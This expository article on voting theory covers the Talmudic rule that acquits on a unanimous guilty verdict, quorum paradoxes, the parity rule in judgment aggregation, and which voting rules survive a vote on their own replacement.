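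If the proposal is to convict, any 22 judges form a winning coalition, but all 23 together lose. This is the smallest possible violation of monotonicity for an anonymous rule with 23 voters. About 96 million pairs of coalitions differ by one judge, and the larger coalition does worse in only 23 of them.

*The Unanimous Verdict According to the Talmud* (Glatt 2013) describes a medieval reading of the passage by Meir Abulafia, who pointed out that the Aramaic word for "acquit" can also mean "send away". On this reading the court sends the defendant to immediate execution, since a unanimous court has no need to wait overnight. The rule would then be monotone. Most commentators take the acquittal literally, though some think it applied only to the Great Sanhedrin of 71 judges.

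They also disagree about the rule's purpose. Zvi Hirsch Chajes, a nineteenth-century rabbi, noted that judges had to show they could argue for a seemingly impossible conclusion before joining the court. If none of them could find anything to say for the defendant, he suspected collusion. Judah Loew, in the sixteenth century, thought that the court's main task was to look for innocence, and that preserving this character mattered more than avoiding the occasional acquittal of a guilty person. Menachem Mendel Schneerson, in the twentieth, saw punishment as a way of cleansing the soul, which someone guilty of an exceptionally grave crime did not deserve. Only Chajes gives a reason to doubt that the defendant is guilty, and the other two explanations would apply even if unanimous courts were always right.

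Modern American law does nearly the opposite. Povilonis (2026) points out in *Nonunanimous Aquittals* that in 49 states a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous either to convict or to acquit. One juror who switches from guilty to not guilty can therefore prevent a conviction, whereas in a Sanhedrin unanimous for guilt the same switch would secure one.

In *A Talmudic constrained voting majority rule*, Bar-El and Schwarz (2021) compare the Talmudic rule with earlier results on juries, treating a unanimous vote to convict as a mistrial rather than an acquittal. Feddersen and Pesendorfer argued in 1998 that requiring unanimity can lead juries to convict innocent people, because a juror's vote makes a difference only if all the others vote guilty, and a juror who takes this into account may vote guilty despite private doubts. Bar-El and Schwarz find that wrongful convictions are less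 likely under the Talmudic rule than in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's calculations or in a 2000 paper by Coughlan, but wrongful acquittals are slightly more likely.

### How much a unanimous vote proves

If judges make independent errors and are right more often than not, every extra vote to convict is further evidence of guilt. Dewan's model keeps these assumptions for honest courts but adds a small probability that someone with power has captured the court. A captured court convicts unanimously whether or not the defendant is guilty.

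Suppose an honest judge votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability 0.8 and an innocent one with probability 0.2, and the court is captured with probability 0.05. A result short of unanimity must come from an honest court, so each vote to convict multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each vote to acquit divides them by 4, as with the independent voters discussed earlier. If k of the 23 judges vote to convict, the votes together multiply the odds of guilt by 4^(2k − 23).

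A unanimous vote can come from either kind of court. Its probability is 0.95 × 0.8²³ + 0.05 ≈ 0.0556 if the defendant is guilty and 0.95 × 0.2²³ + 0.05 ≈ 0.0500 if the defendant is innocent, a ratio of only about 1.1.

| Votes to convict | Odds in favour of guilt |
|---|---|
| 12 | 4 to 1 |
| 13 | 64 to 1 |
| 22 | 4²¹ to 1, about 4.4 trillion to 1 |
| 23 | 1.1 to 1 |

A unanimous vote is such weak evidence of guilt because an honest court is rarely unanimous. Even when the defendant is guilty, all 23 honest judges vote to convict in only 0.6% of trials. With these error rates, a unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence than a vote of 13 to 10 if the probability of capture exceeds about one in 10,700.

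One objection is that when a case is clear, as when a crowd saw the murder, honest judges will all vote the same way, so their agreement is no sign of corruption. Suppose that one guilty defendant in ten is so plainly guilty that every honest judge votes to convict. If the probability of capture is 5%, unanimity favours guilt by only about 3 to 1. If it is 0.1%, unanimity favours guilt by about 106 to 1, which is stronger evidence than the 58 to 1 from a vote of 13 to 10. The evidential argument for the rule therefore works only if capture is fairly common compared with clear cases.

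It also matters whether a corrupt court can produce dissent. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, assume that 1% of trials are biased and that each judge in a biased trial votes to convict with probability 0.95, regardless of the truth. In a fair trial, the probability is 0.75 if the defendant is guilty and 0.14 if not, which are estimates from research on juries. If half of all defendants are guilty, these figures give the following probabilities of guilt:

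| Votes to convict | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 13 | over 99.9% |
| 21 | 95% |
| 22 | 79% |
| 23 | 59% |

Gunn and colleagues conclude that the ancient rule has a sound statistical basis, but warn that real judges talk to one another and so do not vote independently. The Talmudic limit also seems too high on their numbers, because a biased court convicts by about 22 votes to 1 on average. One dissent is therefore little reassurance, and a cautious court would also refuse to convict on 22 votes.

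The same effect appears with fewer people. Gunn and colleagues apply their model to police line-ups, where a biased procedure may lead many witnesses to pick the same innocent suspect. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses who all identify the suspect are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

The figure of 4.4 trillion in Dewan's model is similarly fragile. If a captured court staged a single dissent in one trial out of ten, a vote of 22 to 1 would favour guilt by only about 7 to 1. Dewan proves that the rule remains best as long as staged dissents are rare enough. In this example, a vote of 22 to 1 becomes less convincing than one of 13 to 10 once staged dissents occur in more than about 1% of captured trials.

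### Deterring a corrupt power

Dewan also argues that the rule makes capture less likely in the first place. Suppose a ruler wants a particular defendant convicted and can force the whole court to obey. If a unanimous guilty vote leads to acquittal, the ruler has to make one judge pretend to disagree. This is difficult because two scribes recorded the judges' reasons and the court reconsidered the case overnight. The false dissenter would need a plausible argument for the defendant and would have a night in which to change sides. If this is more trouble than the conviction is worth, the ruler has no reason to capture the court.

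Dewan's argument that a single honest judge could prevent the conviction assumes that the ruler needs the whole court, but 13 of the 23 votes were enough. A ruler who controlled 13 judges and left the other ten alone would almost always succeed in convicting an innocent defendant. The plan would fail only if all ten honest judges also voted to convict by mistake, which happens about once in ten million trials with an error rate of 0.2. The honest judges' dissents would be genuine, so the scribes' records would contain no evidence of the capture. The only partial capture Dewan considers is by a faction that holds all the seats except one.

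The rule therefore seems useful against a power that can intimidate a court only as a whole, and much less useful against one that can bribe judges individually. Dewan's examples partly fit this. Judges in the Moscow show trials convicted without dissent. Poland's governing party packed the Constitutional Tribunal after 2015 to get a reliable majority, and the remaining judges kept dissenting. Dewan accepts that an upper limit would have had no effect there.

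Suppose 22 judges have voted to convict and the last one believes the defendant is innocent. An honest vote leads to an execution, while a vote to convict makes the verdict unanimous and saves the defendant. Glatt reports that Yosef Babad raised this dilemma and left it unresolved, while Chaim ibn Attar held that the judge must vote honestly without considering the effect.

A judge who wants a conviction may have to vote to acquit. In Dewan's model the judges vote in order, from the most junior to the most senior, and everyone hears the earlier votes. If the last judge hears 22 votes to convict and agrees with them, that judge must vote to acquit to get the conviction. Dewan therefore concludes that the rule never frees a defendant whom the last judge of an honest court wants to convict. But this holds only if the judge is willing to vote dishonestly. If judges follow ibn Attar, the rule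 will free some guilty people, although very few if honest unanimity is as rare as in the example.

*Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) gives a justification that involves no corruption. If jurors are more eager to convict than the lawmaker would like, the best rule convicts only when the number of guilty votes falls between a lower and an upper limit. The upper limit gives a juror with doubts a reason to vote not guilty, because an extra guilty vote could exceed it and free a defendant whom the juror wants to convict.

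### Turnout quorums

Under a turnout quorum, a referendum is valid only if a minimum share of eligible voters take part. Opponents can help a proposal pass by voting against it, as in the earlier example of a ten-member group. With 100 eligible voters and a quorum of 50, a proposal with 30 votes in favour fails if 15 people vote against it and passes if 20 do.

Voters now have three choices, so the two-choice definition of monotonicity has to be extended. The obvious way is to treat abstaining as halfway between voting against and voting for. A turnout quorum then violates monotonicity only when someone switches from no to abstaining, which is a step towards the proposal but can defeat it by lowering turnout. Gafni's model does not cover such rules, because Gafni leaves abstentions to future work.

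An approval quorum instead requires a minimum number of supporters, who must also outnumber opponents. This removes the problem because votes against the proposal do not count towards the quorum. The table shows what happens to a proposal with 30 supporters under each kind of quorum.

| Votes against | Turnout | Turnout quorum of 50 | Approval quorum of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 45 | fails | passes |
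| 20 | 50 | passes | passes |
| 29 | 59 | passes | passes |
| 30 | 60 | fails | fails |

The approval quorum of 26 lets through every proposal that the turnout quorum would, because if at least 50 people vote and more than half of them are in favour, there must be at least 26 supporters. The only other proposals it lets through are those that win on a low turnout with little opposition, which is where a boycott works best under the turnout quorum.

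The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, recommends against turnout quorums in its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums*, adopted in June 2022. It gives the example of a proposal that 48% of the electorate support and 5% oppose, while the other 47% intend to abstain. If the quorum is 50%, the opponents would lose heavily by voting but can defeat the proposal by staying at home, because the people who don't care either way also keep turnout down. A boycott also undermines the secret ballot, because if most opponents stay away, anyone seen at a polling station is probably a supporter.

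The usual argument for a quorum is that a small minority should not be able to change the law just because everyone else stayed at home. Serbia's constitutional referendum of 16 January 2022 illustrates this concern. According to the Venice Commission's *Joint opinion on the constitutional and legal framework*, 60.24% of the votes were in favour, but turnout was only 30.65%. About 18% of the electorate had therefore voted for the change, and the result was valid because Serbia had recently abolished its quorum, as the Commission had recommended.

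Either a 50% turnout quorum or a 26% approval quorum would have invalidated this result. The Venice Commission generally advises against approval quorums too, but accepts them for matters of fundamental constitutional significance. An approval quorum seems a better safeguard than a turnout quorum because it protects against change by a small minority, and voting against a proposal can never help it pass.

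### The parity rule

The parity rule accepts a proposal if the number of supporters is odd. With three voters, this is the rule discussed earlier, which accepts with one or three supporters. A staircase light with a switch at each end follows the same rule, so flipping either switch always changes whether the light is on. This works because people can see the light before they flip a switch, whereas voters in a secret ballot can't see the tally before they vote.

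The parity rule breaks monotonicity far more often than the Talmudic rule does, which matters for Gafni's bounded condition. Whenever an odd number of people support a proposal, one more supporter defeats it, so the rule violates monotonicity in half of all pairs of coalitions that differ by one voter. Yet if the number of voters is odd, the rule is anonymous, neutral and null-preserving, and it follows every unanimous vote.

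Its main use is in judgment aggregation, the study of how a group can reach consistent views on several connected questions. Suppose three judges must decide whether Ann was in a house, whether Ben was, and whether the two were either both there or both absent. The first two answers determine the third, and each judge's answers are consistent.

| | Ann was there | Ben was there | Both or neither |
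|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |
| Parity rule | no | no | yes |

The majority answers are contradictory, because they are yes to each person being in the house but no to both or neither being there. The parity rule gives consistent answers, as it always will for these questions. A consistent judge answers yes to one or three of them, so three judges give an odd number of yes answers in total. The number of questions with an odd number of supporters must therefore also be odd, so the group, like each judge, answers yes to one or three questions.

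The parity rule's result is absurd because it contradicts the majority on all three questions and concludes that neither person was there, which no judge believes. *Aggregation of Votes with Multiple Positions on Each Issue* (2015) calls the three-voter version a "minority aggregator" because it sides with the lone voter whenever the group is split.

In *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, Dokow and Holzman (2010) study rules that meet two conditions adapted from Arrow. The group's answer to each question must depend only on its members' answers to that question, and the group must adopt any answer on which everyone agrees. For the questions about Ann and Ben, they show that every such rule is a parity rule applied only to the answers of some odd number of members. If that number is one, the rule is a dictatorship, which is monotone. If it is three or more, the rule is not monotone. A group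 that insists on both conditions must therefore give up monotonicity or accept a dictator.

Dokow and Holzman's main theorem says when even the parity rule is unavailable. Only dictatorships meet the two conditions if and only if the set of consistent answers has both of these properties:

- It is "totally blocked", meaning that a chain of deductions leads from any answer on any question to any answer on any question. The deductions may rely on answers to other questions. For example, if Ann was there, it follows that Ben was there if the third claim is true, and that he was not if it is false.
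- It is not "affine". A set is affine if every restriction on the answers requires an odd or an even number of yes answers to certain questions, as in the example.

Nehring and Puppe had already proved that total blockedness alone forces a dictatorship if the rule must be monotone. Dropping monotonicity therefore helps only when the set is both totally blocked and affine. Affine sets are rare. With five yes-or-no questions, only 2,451 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible sets of consistent answers are affine. Dokow and Holzman call this way out of dictatorship "narrow and unattractive".

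The parity rule offers no way out of Arrow's theorem either. Ranking three candidates x, y and z means deciding whether x beats y, whether y beats z and whether x beats z. Only six of the eight combinations of answers correspond to a ranking, so the rankings don't form an affine set, whose size is always a power of two. If three voters have the rankings that produced the majority cycle described earlier, the parity rule reverses all three comparisons and produces the same cycle in the other direction. Arrow's 1950 proof assumed positive association, but Dokow and Holzman's version for strict rankings requires no such condition, so allowing extra support to backfire does not avoid a dictator.

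In *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity*, Filmus extends the classification to rules that may override a unanimous group. Some of these rules are odd. With only two judges, for instance, the group could answer the questions about Ann and Ben consistently by accepting a claim exactly when both judges accept it or both reject it. Filmus has formalized the paper's main results in Lean, a proof checker.

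## Voting rules that decide on their own replacement

A group can also vote on its voting rule. The Lisbon Treaty, one of Gafni's examples, moved many areas of European Union policy from unanimity to qualified majority voting. Every member state had to ratify the treaty, so the change itself required unanimity. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) lists several national votes of this kind. In 1993 New Zealand's voters replaced first-past-the-post with a mixed-member proportional system, and in 2011 about two thirds of British voters chose to keep first-past-the-post rather than adopt instant runoff.

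When a group votes on whether to replace its voting rule, the current rule is the status quo and a rival rule is the proposal. If the group counts the votes by the current rule, only some rules survive every challenge. Which ones survive depends on which rivals people may propose and on what voters know about future decisions.

### When a quota is stable

Barbera and Jackson consider quotas that can be replaced only by other quotas. Under a quota of s, a change needs at least s votes out of n. Each voter i expects to support a future change with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, and prefers the quota most likely to produce the outcome i will want. A quota s is self-stable if, for every other quota, fewer than s voters prefer that quota to s.

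This question is interesting only if voters are uncertain about the future. If they already know the next proposal and who supports it, only the side that is going to lose wants a different quota. Supporters of a proposal that is going to fail are too few to change the quota. Barbera and Jackson conclude that a vote on the rule at this stage makes no difference, which is right if the rule is proper. Under a quota of one out of three, however, a proposal with one supporter passes, and its two opponents could stop it by first using the same quota to raise the quota to two.

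Their best-known result is that simple majority is the only self-stable quota if all voters have the same probability of supporting a change and n is odd. If n is even, a quota of exactly half the voters is also self-stable. This holds whether the shared probability is 1% or 99%. If k of the n voters support a proposal, each voter has a k/n chance of being one of them, so everyone wants proposals to pass when more than half of the voters support them.

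Gafni's summary of this theorem leaves out the condition that the probabilities are equal, and the result can fail without it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a society of seven voters where five expect to support half of all changes and two expect to support 30%, the five prefer a quota of four and the two prefer five, but simple majority is still the only self-stable quota. If the two expect to support only 25%, the five prefer a quota of three, which becomes the only self-stable quota. Barbera and Jackson use the 30% case to show that the only self-stable quota can be below a majority, but direct calculation gives that result at 25%, not 30%.

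A group may also have no self-stable quota. In one of their examples with five voters, voters 1 to 3 each expect to support half of all changes, voter 4 expects to support 3/8 and voter 5 expects to support 3/16. Voters 1 to 3 prefer a quota of two, voter 4 prefers three and voter 5 prefers four.

| Current quota | Who wants to change it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all five | rises |
| 2 | voters 4 and 5 | rises to 3 |
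| 3 | voters 1, 2 and 3 | falls to 2 |
| 4 | voters 1, 2, 3 and 4 | falls to 3 |
| 5 | all five | falls |

The group can therefore alternate between quotas of two and three forever. The cycle depends on allowing a quota of two out of five, which is not proper. Barbera and Jackson show that if a group allows only quotas of a simple majority or larger, the median of the voters' favourites among these is always self-stable.

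### Choosing among rules for several candidates

In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, Koray (2000) had already asked a similar question about rules that pick a winner from ranked candidates. Koray's voters know everyone's rankings, so each prefers whichever rule elects the candidate they rank higher. A rule is universally self-selective if a group using it to choose from any finite set of neutral rules that includes it can end up choosing it. When two rules elect the same candidate, voters are indifferent between them, and it is enough that some way of ordering the tied rules leads to the current rule being chosen.

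Koray proved that a neutral rule that always elects a candidate whom everyone ranks first is universally self-selective only if it is a dictatorship. The theorem needs at least three candidates, as Koray and Slinko note in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*. They also give an example in which the Borda count does not select itself. Voters 1 and 2 rank five candidates a, b, c, d, e, and voter 3 ranks them e, b, c, d, a. With four points for first place and none for last, b has nine points and a has eight, so the Borda count elects b. A dictatorship of voter 1 would elect a. Voters 1 and 2 prefer a to b, so they prefer the dictatorship to the Borda count. With only two options, the Borda count is the same as majority voting, so a Borda vote between the two rules selects the dictatorship.

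For the neutral rules he considers, Koray also showed that universal self-selectivity is equivalent to monotonicity combined with independence of irrelevant alternatives, so every rule that passes this test is monotone. An easier test can admit rules that are not. Koray and Slinko consider a society that refuses to use any rule that could elect a candidate whom everyone ranks below some other candidate, so only the remaining rules can be rivals. Dictatorships pass this easier test, and so does a rule that sets aside such candidates and then elects whichever of the others a fixed voter likes least. With only two options, this rule follows a unanimous vote and otherwise does the opposite of what the fixed voter wants. With three voters, of whom voter 1 is the fixed one, a proposal passes if only voter 2 supports it but fails if voter 1 supports it too.

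*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* proves that the same neutral rules are self-selective whether a rule must beat many rivals at once, as Koray requires, or only one at a time, as in most referendums. If the voters' rankings always produce a Condorcet winner, electing that candidate is the only self-selective rule that is anonymous, neutral and respectful of unanimous first choices. *Self-Equivalent Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera, 2025) considers rules that leave the decision partly to chance. It shows that if such a rule is anonymous, neutral and monotone and satisfies an optimality condition, it is stable in a similar sense only if it draws one voter at random and lets that voter decide.

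Koray's result does not carry over directly to votes on a single proposal. When there are two options and voters know everyone's preferences, simple majority always selects itself, because a majority already gets the option it wants. Koray also assumes neutrality, which excludes supermajority rules and unanimity.

### Rivals that treat voters unequally

Barbera and Jackson allow rules that favour the status quo, but they consider only anonymous rules, which treat all voters alike. Without this restriction, a majority could vote to replace simple majority rule. Suppose five voters are each equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, independently of one another. Under simple majority, a voter gets their way if at least two of the other four agree with them, which has probability 11/16, or about 69%. Now suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 propose that the three of them decide everything by majority.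 Each of them would get their way with probability 3/4, so all three vote for the change. The other two would get their way with probability only 1/2, so they vote against it, and the change passes by three votes to two.

Azrieli and Kim (2016) asked Barbera and Jackson's question about the wider class of rules in which voters may have different weights. In *On the self-(in)stability of weighted majority rules*, they found that only a few of these rules are self-stable, all of one particular form. Gafni describes them as rules in which some voters hold a veto, all the other voters count equally, and a proposal needs the support of every veto holder and a certain number of the others. Azrieli and Kim think the scarcity of self-stable rules may explain why societies tend to make their voting rules harder to change than their laws.

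*Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) assumes that voters want power. It considers monotone yes-or-no rules and calls a rule stable if none of its minimal winning coalitions could improve its members' position by switching to another rule. Gafni reports that, under the paper's further axioms, the only stable weighted rules are dictatorships.

### Gafni's model

Gafni drops anonymity, neutrality and every other condition except stability itself. The current rule f can be any yes-or-no function on a group of at least three voters. A vote on replacing it has four steps:

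1. The voters share a belief F, a probability distribution over the profiles that future proposals will produce.
2. Each voter values a rule by the probability that its decision matches their own preference. If voter i's preference is vᵢ (1 for a supporter, 0 for an opponent) and S is the coalition of supporters, the value of f to voter i is uᵢ(f, F) = Pr[f(S) = vᵢ].
3. Someone proposes a rival rule f′. Voter i votes for it if uᵢ(f′, F) is greater than uᵢ(f, F), and against it if uᵢ(f′, F) is smaller.
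4. The group counts these votes by the current rule. If C is the coalition that votes for f′, the current rule survives if f(C) = 0.

The belief can take any form. Voters may be independent under it, as Barbera and Jackson assume, or two blocs may always disagree, or a single proposal may be certain to come up. The probabilities can also reflect importance. If one approaching decision matters far more than all the others, voters can put the whole probability on it.

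Two assumptions about behaviour are more questionable. The first is that voters compare only the current rule and its rival, ignoring what the rival might later lead to. Gafni relaxes this assumption in an extension. The second is that they vote for whichever rule they prefer. This is safe under a monotone rule, by the theorem on strategy-proofness, because voting for a change cannot help defeat it. Under a non-monotone rule, a voter who wants the change might do better by voting against it, but the model does not allow for this.

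Under worst-case tie-breaking, a voter who is indifferent between the current rule and its rival may vote either way, and the current rule survives only if no combination of such votes would replace it. Almost no rule survives for every belief voters might hold. Suppose that f accepts some coalition S, and that voters are certain exactly the members of S will support every future proposal. Take any rival that also accepts S but treats some other coalition differently. Voters expect this difference never to matter, so they are all indifferent. If the members of S vote for the rival and the rest vote against it, f accepts the rival. This argument applies to every rule except the one that never accepts anything.

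The argument even rules out dictatorship, although a dictator would have to vote away their own power for no benefit. Gafni mentions a rare similar case, in which the Roman emperor Diocletian abdicated voluntarily when he was ill. Under status-quo tie-breaking, an indifferent voter votes against the change, which seems the more natural assumption. A rule is robustly self-maintaining if, with status-quo tie-breaking, it survives against every rival under every shared belief. Gafni calls this the pessimistic approach because the designer wants the rule to last whatever voters come to expect.

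### Why unanimity fails

Voters who use unanimity may agree to give up their vetoes, even though the rule looks like the safest of all because nobody can lose their veto without consenting. Suppose three voters use unanimity and believe every future proposal will have exactly two supporters, with each pair equally likely.

| Supporters | Under unanimity | Who gets their way | Under simple majority | Who gets their way |
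|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | reject | 3 | accept | 1 and 2 |
| 1, 3 | reject | 2 | accept | 1 and 3 |
| 2, 3 | reject | 1 | accept | 2 and 3 |

Each voter gets their way in a third of decisions under unanimity and in two thirds under simple majority. All three therefore vote for simple majority, giving the proposal the unanimous support it needs. Out of every three proposals, a veto lets each voter block the one they don't want, but other voters block the two they do want.

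Gafni cites Craig and de Búrca's textbook on European Union law for a real example of the same reasoning. Britain's Conservative government was willing to give up its veto because other countries' vetoes were blocking the market liberalisation it wanted. Gafni's other precedent, the replacement of the American Articles of Confederation, is weaker because the states that wanted a change bypassed the unanimity rule instead of using it. The Articles required every state to agree to an amendment, but the new Constitution took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it.

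### Bounded downward sensitivity

The same argument works against any rule that depends on the continued support of too many people. A member of a winning coalition is critical if the coalition loses when that member alone leaves. Gafni's condition, bounded downward sensitivity, requires every winning coalition of three or more members to have at most two critical members. Every robustly self-maintaining rule, monotone or not, must satisfy this condition.

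To prove this, suppose that a winning coalition S has three critical members, a, b and c. Suppose also that the voters believe the supporters of each future proposal will be S without a, S without b or S without c, each with probability 1/3. The current rule rejects the proposal in all three cases. Let the rival be the rule that accepts a proposal when at most one member of S opposes it, so it accepts the proposal in every case.

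| Voter | Gets their way under the current rule | Gets their way under the rival |
|---|---|---|
| a, b or c | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| any other member of S | 0 | 1 |
| anyone outside S | 1 | 0 |

The voters who want the rival are exactly the members of S, and S is a winning coalition, so the group replaces the current rule. The rival is a weighted majority rule that gives each member of S one vote and everyone else none. The proof therefore still works if the group considers only monotone rivals, or only weighted ones.

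The number two comes from the tie-breaking assumption. If only a and b are critical, the corresponding belief has two equally likely proposals, one without a and one without b. Voters a and b then each get their way half of the time under either rule, so both vote for the status quo, and the rival loses the support of both critical members of S.

Most familiar rules fail the condition. Under a quota of s, every member of a winning coalition of exactly s voters is critical, so s can be at most two. A proper quota must also be more than half of the voters. This leaves only two out of three, so in a group of four or more no anonymous monotone rule is robustly self-maintaining, apart from the rule that never accepts anything. The US amendment procedure fails because an amendment that exactly 38 states support has 38 critical supporters. The Canadian procedure also fails, because a proposal that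 only seven provinces support needs all seven to pass.

With five voters under simple majority, {1, 2, 3} is a winning coalition whose members are all critical. If each future proposal has the support of exactly two of these three voters, and voters 4 and 5 always oppose it, simple majority rejects every proposal. Voters 1, 2 and 3 then outvote the other two and give themselves sole control, just as they did when all five voters were equally likely to vote either way.

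### The monotone rules that survive

Bounded downward sensitivity nearly settles the matter for monotone rules. Gafni proves that if a monotone rule accepts unanimous proposals, it is robustly self-maintaining if and only if it is one of the following:

- a dictatorship
- majority voting within a fixed trio
- a quasi-dictatorship

The rule that never accepts anything also survives, since it rejects its own replacement, but it does not accept unanimous proposals.

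To see that no other rule survives, let f be a monotone rule that accepts unanimous proposals and is robustly self-maintaining.

**The rule is null-preserving.** Suppose f accepts a proposal that nobody supports. Then f accepts every proposal, by monotonicity. Let the rival rule be unanimity, and let the voters be certain that everyone will support every future proposal. Both rules would then accept every future proposal, so the voters are indifferent and all vote against the change, but f accepts it.

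**The rule is proper.** Suppose that S and the remaining voters N∖S are both winning coalitions, and that the voters are certain that members of S will support every future proposal and the others will oppose it. Let the rival be a dictatorship of someone in N∖S, which would reject all these proposals. Everyone in N∖S prefers the rival and everyone in S prefers f. Since N∖S is winning, f accepts the rival. So f must be proper, and because it is also monotone, any two of its winning coalitions share a member.

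**Minimal winning coalitions have one or two members.** Every member of a minimal winning coalition is critical, so bounded downward sensitivity rules out three or more members. Null-preservation rules out an empty coalition.

**A coalition of one gives a dictatorship.** If {i} wins, then by monotonicity every coalition that contains i wins. Every winning coalition must contain i, because it must share a member with {i}.

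If all the minimal winning coalitions are pairs, any two of them overlap. By the earlier argument about overlapping pairs, either they all share a voter, which makes f a quasi-dictatorship, or they form a triangle, which makes f majority voting within a trio.

The remaining step is to show that the rules on the list survive. A dictator always gets their way, so no rival rule can be better for the dictator under any belief. If a rival is equally good, status-quo tie-breaking keeps the dictatorship in place.

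The other two cases depend on pairs of voters who get their way whenever they agree. Let i and j be such a pair. When they disagree about a proposal, exactly one of them gets their way, whatever the rule. When they agree, the current rule satisfies both. Hence

uᵢ(f, F) + uⱼ(f, F) = 1 + Pr[i and j agree],

and no rule can give them a higher total. If a rival is better for i, it must be worse for j.

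In a trio, any two members form a pair of this kind, so at most one member can prefer a given rival, and a change needs two. In a quasi-dictatorship, the quasi-dictator forms such a pair with each voter on the list, because a proposal passes if both vote for it and fails if the quasi-dictator votes against it. A change needs the support of the quasi-dictator and someone on the list, who cannot both prefer the rival. This part of the proof holds for any rival, monotone or not.

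### How much the survivors centralise power

With three voters, ten of the eleven weighted majority rules survive, and only unanimity fails. The proportion drops quickly as the number of voters grows. Gafni counts 80 weighted majority rules for four voters, of which 30 survive, and 1,683 for five voters. By the classification, 80 of those 1,683 survive, or fewer than one in twenty: 5 dictatorships, 10 trios and 65 quasi-dictatorships.

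In a group of four or more, there is only one kind of survivor that gives everybody any influence: a quasi-dictatorship with all the other voters on the list. Even there the influence is slight. Using the earlier assumption that five voters are equally likely to vote either way and independent, these are the probabilities that a voter gets their way:

| Rule for five voters | Most powerful voters | Everyone else | Average | Robustly self-maintaining? |
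|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 69% (all five) | – | 69% | no |
| Majority within a trio | 75% (three voters) | 50% | 65% | yes |
| Quasi-dictatorship, all others on the list | 97% (one voter) | 53% | 62% | yes |
| Dictatorship | 100% (one voter) | 50% | 60% | yes |

A voter with no influence gets their way half of the time by luck. Simple majority gives voters their way most often on average here, as it always does when the number of voters is odd, because it satisfies the larger group in every decision. Barbera and Jackson use this short argument to prove a result that earlier authors had reached with much more work. The group therefore accepts a lower average as well as inequality in exchange for stability.

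How worrying this is depends on whether it is reasonable to demand stability under every belief and against every rival. Simple majority is stable only with limits on both. Among five voters, it is stable if they are all equally likely to support changes and may propose only other quotas. The example of the trio shows that it can be replaced if rules that treat voters unequally are allowed, even though the belief treats everyone alike. It can also lose to another quota if the belief is lopsided. Suppose voters 4 and 5 will support every future proposal, joined each time by one of the other three, chosen at random. Simple majority would accept every proposal, and voters 1, 2 and 3 would each get their way a third of the time. A quota of four would reject every proposal, and each of them would get their way two thirds of the time, so they vote for it, and their three votes are enough to adopt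 it.

Many groups would rule out the first threat on principle, since few constitutions let a majority strip the minority of its votes. The second is harder to rule out, because nobody can forbid voters to expect that they will often be on the losing side. Gafni is mainly concerned with organisations that run on smart contracts, where the first threat is also realistic. Votes there usually come with tokens that people can buy, and a motion to pay interest on tokens shifts power towards the largest holders without mentioning the voting rule.

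The model also assumes that voters care only about getting their way. Koray and Slinko mention Houy's alternative, in which people judge voting rules for their own sake and may object to a dictatorship even if it would serve them well. They consider the objection important but do not think voters can ignore consequences altogether. A group whose members valued equality enough could keep simple majority under any belief, but Gafni's result would still show how much they were giving up to keep it.

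The classification relies on monotonicity to determine a rule from its minimal winning coalitions, which do not determine a non-monotone rule. A non-monotone rule can have the same winning pairs as a trio or a quasi-dictatorship and still reject some of the larger coalitions that contain them. The arguments that a rule must be proper and null-preserving and must have few critical members have counterparts for every yes-or-no rule, monotone or not.

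## Bounded monotonicity violation

If a rule need not be monotone, a losing coalition can contain a winning one. A robustly self-maintaining rule must still meet four conditions. It must be proper and null-preserving, and it must satisfy bounded downward sensitivity, whose proof did not use monotonicity. The fourth condition, which is new, is that if two coalitions S and T both lose, then S ∩ T, the voters who belong to both, must also lose. Every monotone rule meets this condition because S ∩ T is a subset of S, which loses.

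### The beliefs that topple a violator

A voter's choice between the current rule and a rival depends only on the profiles where the two rules differ. If the current rule rejects a proposal that the rival would accept, the proposal's supporters gain from the change and its opponents lose. The reverse holds if the current rule accepts a proposal that the rival would reject. Each voter weights these gains and losses by their probabilities and votes for the rival only if the total is positive.

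For three of the conditions, this table gives a belief and a rival that together replace any rule that violates the condition:

| Condition | Voters expect that | Rival | Who votes for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-preserving | only voter 1 will support each future proposal | dictatorship of voter 1 if the current rule accepts such proposals, otherwise of voter 2 | nobody |
| Proper (S and N∖S do not both win) | exactly the members of S will support each future proposal | dictatorship of a voter outside S | everyone outside S |
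| Overlap (if S and T lose, so does S ∩ T) | the supporters will be either S or T, with equal probability | dictatorship of a voter in S ∩ T | everyone in S ∩ T |

In the first row, the two rules agree on every proposal the voters expect, so everyone is indifferent and votes against the change. A rule that accepts proposals without any supporters then adopts the rival. The second row uses the earlier argument for monotone rules, which also works for rules that are not monotone. All three rivals are dictatorships, which are monotone, so considering only monotone rivals would not protect the group.

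The third row works like a package deal. Suppose a town's voting rule would reject both a swimming pool and a library, and a rival rule would accept both. Residents who want both projects would get their way twice instead of never, so they vote for the change. Residents who want only one would get it along with a project they oppose. They break even, and because ties favor the status quo, they vote against the change. Residents who want neither would lose on both and also vote against it. The rival rule therefore replaces the current one if the residents who want both projects form a winning coalition.

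Under the parity rule, which accepts a proposal if the number of supporters is odd, a single voter can become dictator against everyone else's votes. Suppose there are five voters, and they expect {1, 2} to support half of all future proposals and {2, 3} to support the other half. The parity rule would reject all of these proposals, even though voter 2 supports them all. Someone now proposes to make voter 2 a dictator. Voters 1 and 3 vote against the change because they would get their way half of the time under either rule, and voters 4 and 5 vote against it because they would be worse off. Only voter 2 votes in favour, and since one is odd, the parity rule accepts the proposal.

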